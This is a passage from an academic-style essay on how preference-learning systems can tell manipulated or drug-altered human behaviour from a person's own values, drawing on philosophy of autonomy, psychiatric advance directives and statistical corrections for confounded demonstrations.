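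### Ordinary changes

Most changes in behaviour are not caused by manipulation, and many don't reflect a change in values. Sheng and colleagues also ran PRISM on recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It divided the recordings into periods of reaching for or moving away from an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments or doing nothing. These are stages of one task, and the operators wanted the same thing throughout, but PRISM modelled them as switching reward functions every few seconds.

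Zhu and colleagues got similar results in another experiment. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers switched the spouts whenever a mouse had learned which one to choose. Using HIQL, they found three regimes. In one, the mice chose correctly 86% of the time. In another they seemed disengaged and chose correctly 64% of the time, and in the third they kept trying the other spout and were right 56% of the time. The mice very likely wanted water in all three, so a change in how an animal pursues a goal can look like a change in the goal, as with levodopa's effects on planning and haste.

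The person's own learning is probably the most common source of confusion. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still finding out how a small grid world worked. A learner had to identify each person's reward function from 25 candidates. After watching 181 attempts, a learner that wrongly assumed the person's way of acting was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing. It did worst on the earliest attempts, when the person knew least. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced person as a beginner, was about as harmful.

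One response is to discard the early data. Researchers often let people practise before recording them, and Ashwood and colleagues left out roughly the first 25 trajectories from each mouse. But Giles and Chan found that a person who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one who has finished, as long as the system inferring those preferences models how the person learns. Suppose someone can press one of two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so we can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. A beginner who presses the left button, gets an apple and presses left again probably likes apples.

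The learner's model of how people learn didn't have to be exact. In most cases the learner did well even with the wrong value for a parameter that controls how people learn from delayed rewards. All of this was in simulation. In one of the conditions tested, where people chose much more consistently, experienced people were more informative.

These results suggest a way to tell learning from manipulation. Someone who is learning changes their behaviour in response to the outcomes of their earlier actions, so the change should follow a surprise, such as finding an unexpected apple. A drug changes behaviour whether or not anything surprising has happened. The distinction is less clear for social influence, because other people's reactions are also outcomes that a person learns from.

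Growing up is the hardest ordinary change to distinguish from manipulation. It is slow and permanent, it has no single cause, and it changes what people want as well as how they pursue it. A record of almost anyone's behaviour from age 12 to 25 will show a large shift in values.

The learner therefore has to estimate how often a detected shift is due to manipulation. Suppose a person goes through 1,000 shifts a year from hunger, tiredness, changes of task and the like, and 10 from a drug. Even if the learner detects every shift, a given shift has only a 1% chance of being due to the drug. Now suppose the record also includes what the person swallowed. If a dose came shortly before all 10 drug shifts and, by coincidence, before 2 of the other 1,000, a shift that follows a dose has an 83% chance of being due to the drug. Recording the person for ten years instead of one would multiply these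 counts by ten and leave both percentages the same.

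## Once a value shift is found, which values are the person's own?

Even after a learner has identified when a person's values shifted and what they were before and after, it still has to decide which to serve. The obvious rule is to serve the person's sober values. Four cases show how widely this rule applies.

- Someone spikes a man's drink with a drug that makes him want to hurt people. It wears off overnight, and in the morning he is horrified.
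- A patient has taken an antidepressant for ten years. She chose to take it, and she regards the person she is on it as herself. Whenever she stops, she loses interest in her children and her work.
- A woman grew up in a closed sect and values obedience to its elders above everything else. She has never held any other values.
- A volunteer took psilocybin once. Ever since, he has cared less about his career and more about other people, much as some participants in the psilocybin trial reported.

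The rule works for the man, but for the patient it picks values that she disowns. It gives no answer for the woman, who has never been free of the sect's influence, or for the volunteer, who was sober before the session and is sober now.

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a desire or value is someone's own. Most were writing about free will and autonomy, but their tests apply just as well to a learner choosing which values to treat as the person's own.

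### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also want to be rid of that desire. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. On his account, people make a desire their own by having a second-order volition in its favour.

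Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, but acts on his craving instead. Rostbøll quotes Frankfurt as saying that this addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is glad to have the craving and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it.

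These attitudes can affect behaviour. An unwilling addict may flush his supply down the toilet on Sunday, pay for a clinic on Monday and buy more of the drug on Tuesday. An ordinary IRL system would average these actions and infer that he moderately likes the drug. Frankfurt's test gives special weight to what he did on Sunday and Monday, when he was trying to change what he would want later.

The patient, the woman and the volunteer all pass the test with their present values. The patient wants the desires she has on the antidepressant and renews her prescription to keep them. The woman wants to be obedient and prays for help when she feels rebellious. The volunteer is pleased with how he has changed. The man's result may depend on when someone asks him. In the morning he disowns his violence. If the drug gave him only the urge to hurt people, he would have fought the urge during the night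 too, like the unwilling addict. But if it also made him proud of the urge, he would have passed the test while drugged.

The willing addict raises the same difficulty. He and the patient both take a drug every day, approve of its effects and act to preserve them. If the drug produced his approval, it seems wrong to call the craving his own, but Frankfurt's test can't rule this case out because it depends only on how someone's desires fit together at one time. Asking whether he approves of his approval doesn't help, since a drug could produce that too.

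Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a 1975 essay, he argued that if someone identifies with the desire they act on, how they came to identify with it is irrelevant to their responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* lists several later revisions of his account. In one, what matters is *wholeheartedness*, which means that a person has no remaining wish to change how their desires are arranged. This explains why a person doesn't need an endless series of higher desires to approve the lower ones, but sufficiently thorough manipulation would produce wholeheartedness too.

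### How the values arose

Other philosophers concluded that a value's history matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that people lack autonomy if others influenced them so decisively that we wouldn't consider their identification with a motive their own choice. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, asks whether free action requires desires with a "pedigree of authenticity".

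Under John Christman's 1991 test, a desire is autonomous if the person paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist that development, or wouldn't have resisted it if they had paid attention. Their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and their lack of resistance must not come from anything that impairs reflection.

The man would certainly have resisted if he had seen someone spike his drink, so the violent values aren't his. The patient watched the antidepressant change her and was grateful. The volunteer passes the test if he would have accepted the change in his values as well as the drug. The woman might hear exactly how the elders trained her as a child and feel no resentment, but the training may be the reason she feels none.

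A case in Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) separates the historical view from Frankfurt's. Ann is a philosopher who came to value her work above almost everything through her own reflection. Her colleague Beth has wider interests until their dean has her brainwashed, without her knowledge, into sharing Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as happy about it. Frankfurt's test can't distinguish the two, and neither can a learner that sees only their behaviour from then on. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous with respect to these values, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life, she can't realistically get rid of the new values, and she didn't arrange to be brainwashed.

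The last condition matters because an antidepressant also works without going through the patient's reasoning, but the patient arranged for it to do so. The volunteer arranged to take psilocybin, but it's less clear that he arranged to have new values. If the consent form warned him that people's priorities sometimes change permanently, he took that risk knowingly. If it mentioned only nausea and anxiety, his position is closer to Beth's, even if he is happy now.

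A common objection is that every value has causes the person didn't choose, such as the parents, language or school that gave them their first values. If an unchosen cause were enough to disqualify a value, nobody would have any values of their own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the usual reply, that autonomous people need not be the ultimate source of their values as long as they can assess them critically. Dworkin later moved in the same direction, requiring only that people be able to change their preferences in light of reflection that nobody has forced on them.

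On this reply, the sect's influence matters only if it has left the woman unable to reconsider her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bernard Berofsky's point that some inner states undermine autonomy because they persist whatever the person experiences. If the woman has learned to treat every doubt as a temptation to overcome, evidence against the elders will only make her more obedient. If she has seriously wondered whether they are wrong and decided they aren't, she has a much better claim to her values. But an inability to reconsider can't always disqualify a value. Many parents could not stop loving their children whatever they learned, and hardly anyone would conclude that the love isn't theirs.

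### Wanting only what is available

The woman may also have come to want the only life she can have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when a lack of options has shaped it through a process the person doesn't control. He distinguishes this from deliberate character planning, in which someone accepts that they can't have a thing and tries to want it less, and from learning, in which someone who has tried both options finds out which they prefer.

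According to Elster, if someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity can't have produced the desire. A preference that came from a lack of options may also reverse when the options return, whereas one based on experience should last. Both ideas could help a learner, since they concern what people do when their circumstances change. While the woman can't leave, a learner can't infer her values from her staying, because the noisy-choice formula gives the only available option a probability of 1 whatever she values. If a cousin offers her a room in the city, her choice becomes some evidence of what she values.

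A sect member who is offered a room elsewhere might refuse it because she has no money, has no friends outside the sect and strongly expects to go to hell if she leaves. Values she adopted to adapt to life in the sect may also have become habits that persist once she is free to go. So her staying is weak evidence that the sect's values were her own, although leaving would be good evidence that they were not fully hers.

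Elster's view can also seem too harsh on people who adapt sensibly. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess hasn't deceived himself, even if he never decided to love chess and would go back to running if he could. It seems better to treat an adaptive preference as a reason to offer someone more options than as proof that the preference isn't theirs. Nobody took options away from the man or the volunteer, so Elster's account hardly applies to them. It may apply to the patient, because if depression makes every goal look unreachable, her values without the antidepressant are the adaptive ones.

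### What informed reflection would preserve

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information available. He is less concerned with where the desire came from. A man who avoids dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose his aversion after vividly considering, many times, how rarely dogs bite. The process must rely on information alone, without anyone's prestige, loaded language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced feelings. Peter Railton's related account concerns what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Both accounts are close to the idea of considered values.

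Information probably wouldn't stop the drugged man, because he already knows that punches hurt and throws them for that reason. Brandt's ban on artificially induced feelings could exclude reflection while drugged, but it might also cover the patient's antidepressant. Without the antidepressant, she can't vividly imagine enjoying her children's company, however much she knows about it. What someone values after reflection therefore seems to depend on the state they reflect in, so choosing that state is very close to choosing their values.

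One reply is to choose the state by how well someone can think in it, not by what they value. We can check whether people remember what they have just heard, follow an argument and notice when evidence counts against their views. By this standard, the patient reflects better while taking the antidepressant, and most people reflect worse when very drunk. The standard is less helpful if the man's drug makes him cruel but leaves him perfectly lucid. It also can't help the woman if her training is thorough enough. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational, whatever its origin, if no amount of vivid information would extinguish it.

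An altered state could even be better for judging values. Kähönen (2023), in *Psychedelic unselfing*, argues that this is sometimes true of psychedelics, building on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's view that preoccupation with ourselves hides much of the world from us. If people usually give too much importance to whatever concerns them personally, a drug that temporarily reduces this bias may let them appreciate things they had neglected. Kähönen considers this an initial justification for the values they come to hold as a result. One example is a young businessman who told Albert Hofmann, the inventor of LSD, that the drug had turned him from a pure materialist into someone who cared about art, literature and philosophy.

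This supports the volunteer's new values, provided he was too self-centred before. Someone who thinks he had the balance about right could describe the same experience as a distortion. The argument also covers only some of the changes people report. For example, Kähönen's review includes a shift towards less authoritarian politics but does not connect it with reduced self-centredness.

A designer might try to avoid choosing a state by choosing a date. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, count a course of events as reflectively endorsed if:

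D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, including changes in the person's preferences and beliefs, and θ_T is what the person prefers at time T. D measures how dissatisfied they are with τ, judged by those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. If T is midnight, the man may be quite satisfied with his evening, but if T is breakfast time, he is appalled. The woman may be satisfied at every T for the rest of her life. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on T, and they combine this condition with others, including limits on manipulation.

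### Is the undrugged state special?

Philosophers have argued about drugged and undrugged values most directly in the debate on *moral enhancement*, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to improve people's moral dispositions. Part of this debate concerns an experiment with hypothetical dilemmas, in which people on citalopram, a drug that acts on serotonin, were less willing to endorse killing one person to save several others. John Harris and Sarah Chan concluded that if serotonin affects moral behaviour, it makes it worse by subordinating judgement to emotion. They regard education, the influence of parents and peers, good examples and moral reasoning as the most reliable ways to improve people.

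Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, reply that everyone's brain already contains serotonin. If more of it makes moral judgement worse, that is a reason to reduce it, not to leave it alone. Anyone who opposes both raising and lowering it has to show that the present level is best. The present level is unlikely to be best, because evolution favours reproduction over moral goodness and people's levels differ.

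Harris and Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats, would have done so if he had been more averse to harming people. Kahane and Savulescu answer that if he acted because his serotonin level was low, we should consider lowering other people's. But they doubt that this was the reason, because citalopram changed the answers only of people with high empathic concern, and Schuringa may not have been one of them.

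This is a strong argument against assuming that sober values are *better*, but it doesn't show that values produced by a drug belong to the person. If someone secretly drugged a selfish man's coffee every morning and he became generous, his values might improve without becoming his own. Kahane and Savulescu themselves recommend only morally permissible means. Avoiding chemicals doesn't guarantee that values are someone's own either. Harris and Chan approve of peer influence, but it also led many of Asch's students to give wrong answers.

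### The Russian nobleman

A person who expects their values to change can try to decide in advance which ones will count as their own. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks, and tells her to regard him as a corrupted later self if he loses these ideals. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

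Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly feel bound by her promise. She made it to the young man she married, and if she sees her husband as a later self who has replaced him, her husband can't release her from it, just as nobody can release us from a promise to someone who has died. Parfit can say this without claiming that the two men are literally different people, because on his view what matters in someone's survival is a set of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can weaken over time. Commitments and guilt may weaken with them. Parfit suggests that a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize might no longer deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty.

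There is also a good case for letting the later self decide. As Parfit says, most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to them. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The older nobleman may have learned something about farming, peasants or politics that the younger one couldn't have known, and he is the one who has to live with the decision. If the earlier self always decided, people could never outgrow the convictions they held when they were young.

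Parfit treats addiction differently. Suppose a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, the friend can later refuse him without believing that he has become someone else. The same is true of someone in extreme pain, and of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them.

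This distinction helps with three of the four cases. The man's judgement was clouded, at least if the drug affected more than his desires, so what he wanted that night doesn't override what he wanted before and after. The patient and the volunteer can think clearly, so their present values count even if an earlier self would have objected. The distinction doesn't help with the woman, who has no earlier self who could have left instructions.

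People's sense that someone has become a different person also depends on whether they like the change. In Tobia's *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), 140 people read either Parfit's story or a reversed version, in which the man wants to keep the land when he is young and give it away when he is older. They answered on a scale from 1 (he is the same person and can release his wife from her promise) to 7 (he is a different person and can't). The average was 3.63 for Parfit's version and 2.85 for the reversed one. Another 140 people read about Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain.

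| Story | Change for the worse | Change for the better |
|---|---|---|
| The Russian nobleman | 3.63 | 2.85 |
| Phineas Gage | 3.26 | 2.61 |

The differences are modest, and all four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale. One standard deviation in the nobleman experiment looks like a misprint. If it were correct, the difference in that experiment would fall just short of statistical significance. *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports another experiment in which the direction of a change affected neuroethical judgements.

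So when we feel that the violent man "wasn't himself" and that the patient on her antidepressant is herself, we may partly be expressing approval of gentleness and recovery. We can check for this by reversing a case. Suppose the man has always been cruel, and the spiked drink makes him kind for one night. By Christman's and Mele's tests, the cruel values are still his own. Even so, we may not want a machine to help him act on them, because they are bad values.

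### Advance instructions in psychiatry

Some people with severe mental illness make arrangements much like the nobleman's. In a *self-binding directive*, also called a Ulysses contract, a patient consents in advance to involuntary treatment during a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient can't revoke the directive in the circumstances they wrote it for, and Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

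*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 932 people with the condition, which causes episodes of mania and depression. Of these, 77% thought the directives were a good idea, 13% were unsure and 10% were against them. The researchers examined the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that they wanted to die only when depressed, and that they were "a different person" then. Among the 65 opponents, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was valid. One enjoyed being manic and found it a happy and productive time.

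Fewer than 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by telling them that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably fairly well when they filled it in and might have answered differently during a manic episode, so the survey can't prove that the well self should take priority. It is still valuable evidence because many respondents knew both states from experience. In the group that gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their illness at least once.

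Most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would override their wishes only once they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Losing that capacity is like Parfit's clouded judgement, and doctors can assess it without deciding which values are better. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that Ulysses contracts are usually meant to apply while the patient is probably still legally competent, such as when an addict wants to give in to a craving or a bipolar patient shows the first signs of mania. The contract then allows one competent self to overrule another, so the example of the general's second order becomes a serious objection.

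Even supporters of directives worried that one might go out of date, because someone could change their mind while well and forget to rewrite it. An old instruction is therefore much stronger evidence if the person confirmed it the last time they were well.

### Legitimate ways to change

Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A learner that always restored people's earlier values would violate this rule by undoing legitimate changes. Legitimacy, for Ammann, depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are good. The provisional criterion is self-determination, meaning how far people direct the change and how easily they can slow, stop or redirect it.

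The man had no control over the drug in his drink. The patient can ask her doctor to reduce the dose at any time. The woman had very little control as a child and may have little now. The volunteer's case lies in between, because he could have refused the psilocybin but couldn't stop the experience halfway through. But an option to stop can't be strictly necessary, because an alcoholic who signs himself into a locked clinic gives up that option on purpose, and few people would call his recovery illegitimate.

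*Who's in Charge?* (2026) turns similar ideas into instructions for classifying real conversations with AI models. It does not count a value judgement as distorted if the AI helped the user put into words values they already held, if the user adjusted their values after the AI corrected a factual mistake, or if the user kept a critical distance and reached their own conclusions. These distinctions are practical because people often give their reasons in conversation, while a record of actions usually lacks them.

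### Where the tests agree

Apart from Elster's, which mostly concerns the sect, the tests give these results:

| | Man with the spiked drink | Patient on the antidepressant | Woman from the sect | Volunteer after psilocybin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Sober values, unless the drug also made him approve of violence | Values on the drug | Sect's values | New values |
| Christman and Mele | Sober values | Values on the drug | Depends on whether she can reconsider | New values, if he knew the risk |
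| Brandt | Sober values, if he reflects sober | Values on the drug, if she may reflect on it | Depends on what information would change | Probably new values |
| Clear-headed later self | Sober values | Values on the drug | Sect's values | New values |
| Ammann | Sober values | Values on the drug | Sect's values are doubtful | Probably new values |

The tests largely agree about the man and the patient, and about the volunteer if he knew the drug might change his values. In these cases, each person judges the change the same way before and after it. The man would have refused the drug beforehand and disowns its effects afterwards, so a learner can serve his sober values. The patient and the informed volunteer accepted the influence beforehand and endorse the result afterwards, so the learner can serve their new values. Their endorsement counts for more if they were clear-headed both times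 and could have changed course in between.

The tests give different answers when someone would have refused a change but welcomes it afterwards, like Beth, or when there was no "before", as with the woman. Cases where a person consents to a change and later regrets it are also difficult, because how they acquired the new values is a reason to count those values as their own, even though they now reject them.

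In Armstrong's heroin model, the person's eagerness for more heroin after a forced dose doesn't show that they welcome the change. If they also throw the heroin away, ask friends to hide it or try to get into a clinic, they are an unwilling addict, and their earlier values count as their own under both Frankfurt's test and the historical tests. If they do none of these things when they easily could, and take steps to maintain the craving, they may be a willing addict. In that case, the new values count as their own under Frankfurt's test, but the earlier ones still do under the historical tests.

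## How can a learner correct for manipulated demonstrations?

Even after a designer decides that a learner should serve someone's sober values, the learner has to estimate those values from a record that includes manipulated behaviour. Statisticians would call the drug or social pressure a *confounder*, a hidden factor, separate from the person's values, that affects behaviour and is more common in some situations than in others.

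*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from driving. The car in front slowing down affects both what a driver does and how much space is left between the cars. If the recordings leave out the slowing, a machine that uses IRL to imitate the driver may drive worse than the driver.

A drug can mislead a learner in a similar way. Suppose a man takes a drug on 80% of occasions with friends and 10% of occasions at work. As before, he prefers refraining from harm by 2 units when sober, and the drug reverses that preference. If a learner compares his behaviour in the two places without knowing about the drug, it infers a preference of −0.99 with friends and 1.42 at work. It concludes that his friends make him prefer violence, although they have no effect on him. If it compares only his sober choices, it finds a preference of 2 in both places.

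### Recording the influence

The simplest correction is to record the influence, sort the choices by condition and fit a separate reward function to each. In the earlier example with 700 sober choices and 300 drugged ones, this gives a preference of about 2 for the sober choices and −2 for the drugged ones, instead of a single 0.63. How precise the sober estimate is depends only on the number of sober choices. Its margin of error is about 0.2 units with 700 choices and about 1.4 with 20.

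The learner has to label each choice correctly as drugged or sober. If the drug lasts eight hours and the learner assumes six, it mislabels a quarter of the drugged choices as sober, and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.43. The sober choices also have to come from comparable situations. If the man takes the drug only when he is already furious, his sober choices show what he values when calm, and the learner has no evidence of how he would treat people when furious and sober.

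This method can't work for someone nobody has observed sober, or for a recruit who meets prisoners only when he is with his unit.

### Estimating how much is missing

If nobody recorded the influence, a learner can still estimate how much relevant information is missing from the data. Benac and colleagues' method first runs ordinary IRL on all the data. It then holds the resulting reward function fixed and looks for the smallest extra rewards, different for each trajectory, that would make the person's actions look close to optimal. The average size of these extra rewards measures how much unrecorded information would be needed to make the odd behaviour rational.

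In a simulated navigation task, the agents knew which way to turn at certain points but the learner didn't. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined the route and 2.7 when two independent facts did. Benac and colleagues also used intensive-care records of how clinicians treated low blood pressure. When the learner knew only the time of each decision, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding measurements that barely predict treatment left it at 13.6, while adding all the recorded measurements reduced it to 5.6. The adjustments also made the clinicians' choices much easier to predict, but this is less impressive because the method fits each trajectory's adjustment to the same actions it then predicts.

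For a person who is sometimes drugged, each trajectory could be one day. The frozen reward function would have a preference of 0.63 for refraining, so a sober day would need an adjustment of about 1.4 and a drugged day about −2.6. The learner could then ask someone to investigate the days with the largest adjustments. But the frozen reward function isn't the person's sober one. The method also assumes that people act almost optimally, so it treats whatever is missing from the reward function as a good reason for what they did, even if it was a spiked drink.

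### Discarding suspect choices

Economists face a related problem when they judge a policy by people's choices and those choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule gives no ranking for the person who sometimes harms and sometimes refrains, which is less informative than a preference of 0.63 but, unlike that figure, isn't wrong.

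Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting some choices aside to get a ranking from conflicting ones. A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood what they were choosing between, for example because they weren't paying attention, forgot something or predicted the consequences badly. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right, and nobody concludes that they want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel define a *mistake* as a suspect choice that the person's non-suspect choices contradict. Evidence that a choice is suspect has to come from outside the choices themselves, such as from neuroscience or a test of what the person knew.

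Their main application is addiction. The model in Bernheim and Rangel (2004), *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, has three premises: addicts often take the drug by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and they know they are sensitive and try to manage it. In a "cold" state, a person weighs the consequences of taking the drug. A cue, such as a familiar bar, can put them in a "hot" state, in which they take it regardless of their preferences.

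Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, give a biological explanation for this. The brain has a fast system that learns which actions tend to bring rewards in which conditions, and slower reasoning can overrule it. Addictive drugs act on the fast system directly, as well as through the pleasure they give, so it predicts rewards wrongly. This fits behaviour that would be odd if people simply wanted the drug. Addicts check themselves into locked clinics and take medicines that make alcohol unpleasant. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. Soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after returning home than other young male addicts, perhaps because home had fewer of the cues they associated with the drugs.

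A learner that followed this theory would ignore drug use in the presence of cues and rely on choices made elsewhere, such as paying for the clinic. This assumes that people judge better away from the cues. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge a rival view of temptation in general, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and are too intellectual about it beforehand. They say that choices alone can't settle this, so they want evidence about how the brain processes information.

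The rule also misses some cases of manipulation, because it counts only errors in how a person understands the options as mistakes, not what they choose given that understanding. A man on a drug that makes him cruel but leaves him lucid knows what his options are, so the rule doesn't treat his violent choices as suspect. To discard them, a learner must also judge that the values behind them aren't his own.

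### How good does a filter have to be?

In practice, a learner will catch some manipulated choices and miss others. Suppose a filter is applied to the same 1,000 choices, and it removes 80% of the 300 drugged choices and wrongly removes 10% of the 700 sober ones. This leaves 630 sober choices and 60 drugged ones. The person refrains in about 562 of these 690 and harms someone in 128, so the inferred preference is ln(562 / 128), or 1.48. This is much better than the unfiltered estimate of 0.63, but still well below the sober preference of 2.

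| Drugged choices caught | Sober choices wrongly removed | Inferred preference for refraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.63 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.02 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.48 |
| 80% | None | 1.52 |
| 95% | 10% | 1.84 |
| 99% | 10% | 1.97 |

A filter that removes drugged choices should be strict when the learner has plenty of data. Every drugged choice it misses lowers the estimate, while mistakenly removing sober choices at random does almost no harm beyond shrinking the sample.

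To avoid discarding data, the learner could keep every choice and weight it by the probability that the person was sober. In this example, that gives an estimate of only 1.17, because the pile the filter would have discarded is mostly drugged and now gets some weight. The learner can do better if it knows the filter's error rates. It then knows what share of each pile is drugged, and it can observe how often the person refrains in each pile. That gives two equations with two unknowns, the sober and drugged rates of refraining, and solving them recovers the preference of 2.

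All of this depends on the filter using something other than the behaviour itself, such as a blood test or the time since a dose. Suppose instead that a designer removes 80% of all harmful acts because they look out of character. This builds the designer's assumption that people are kind into the results, adding ln(5), or 1.61 units, to everyone's inferred preference. The inferred preference of the person who is drugged 30% of the time is now 2.24, which looks like a success. But the figure for someone who has never taken the drug is 3.61 instead of 2, and for a sober sadist with a preference of −2 it is −0.39, almost indifferent.

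The calculation also assumes that the drugged choices a filter misses are typical of drugged choices. They may be the ones that look most like sober behaviour, which would do less damage. In *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) mixed deliberately harmful demonstrations into a set of 1,000 from a simulated world with a cliff. When 10% were harmful, a machine trained on the inferred rewards did noticeably worse, but the damage was smaller if the harmful demonstrations had to resemble the genuine ones closely.

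### Modelling the deviation

A learner can try to explain distorted behaviour instead of removing it. This keeps all the data and can make the distortion informative. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation and false beliefs.

A learner can model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

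In the paper's example, a woman called Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Suppose a donut is worth 6 units to her on arrival and −4 one step later, while the café is worth nothing on arrival and 6 one step later. The café is better overall, by 6 to 2. With k at 1, and the donut shop five steps away and the café seven, the café seems worth 0.67 and the donut 0.43, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut seems worth 4 and the café, now two steps away, 1.5, so she goes in. Alice is *naive*, meaning that she doesn't foresee this change. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*. She knows what would happen at the donut shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

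The learner considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and foresight, and uses Bayes' rule to find which ones best explain a person's route. Beth's detour makes little sense for someone who just likes donuts. She may have been avoiding temptation, or heading for a noodle shop on the way without knowing it had closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated several explanations of a route like Alice's or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that evidence, and the model and the people agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route. In the third, 50 people saw someone eat at the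 donut shop twice and the café once, with a detour like Beth's on the way to the café. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for donuts.

The last result is weaker than it looks. With one answer from each of 50 people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, twice what the paper reports, so they may have been evenly split. The experiments also measure whether the learner agrees with human observers, not whether either is right, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard.

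This approach suits craving, which resembles temptation, and any drug whose effect researchers understand well. A learner can infer the sober preference of 2 from drugged behaviour alone, but only if it already knows that the drug exactly reverses the preference. Evans and colleagues' model assumes that people's underlying preferences stay the same, so a learner using it would mistake a real change in values for temptation, a false belief or noise.

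Learning the deviation from the same record may be impossible. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a simple kind of bias. Suppose a gambler learns by experience which slot machine pays best, but mistakes 30% of losses for wins. A machine that pays out 40% of the time then seems to pay out 58% of the time (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), so the gambler behaves exactly like an unbiased gambler whose machine does pay out 58% of the time. An observer who sees only which machines the gambler plays can do no better than guess which of the two it is, however long they watch.

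The proof assumes that the observer sees neither the payout rates nor the results. A learner that also recorded the result of each choice could sometimes tell the gamblers apart, so recording results may be more useful than recording more actions.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. The more confident a gambler with this bias already is, the more of their losses they overlook. If the observer makes a gambler's favourite machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased gambler gives up on it, while a biased one who is confident enough keeps playing. The test can fail for a fixed bias, because someone who misses some wins but recognises every loss reacts to a losing streak just as an unbiased person does. Rigging people's experiences to find out what they value also makes the learner an influence on them.

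### Borrowing from other people or contexts

When a person has no usable sober behaviour, a learner can use the behaviour of similar people instead. Bernheim and Rangel suggest this for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with advanced dementia. An economist would replace the suspect choices with those of a similar person whose decision-making is intact. Two people might count as similar if, for example, they choose alike in situations where neither is impaired.

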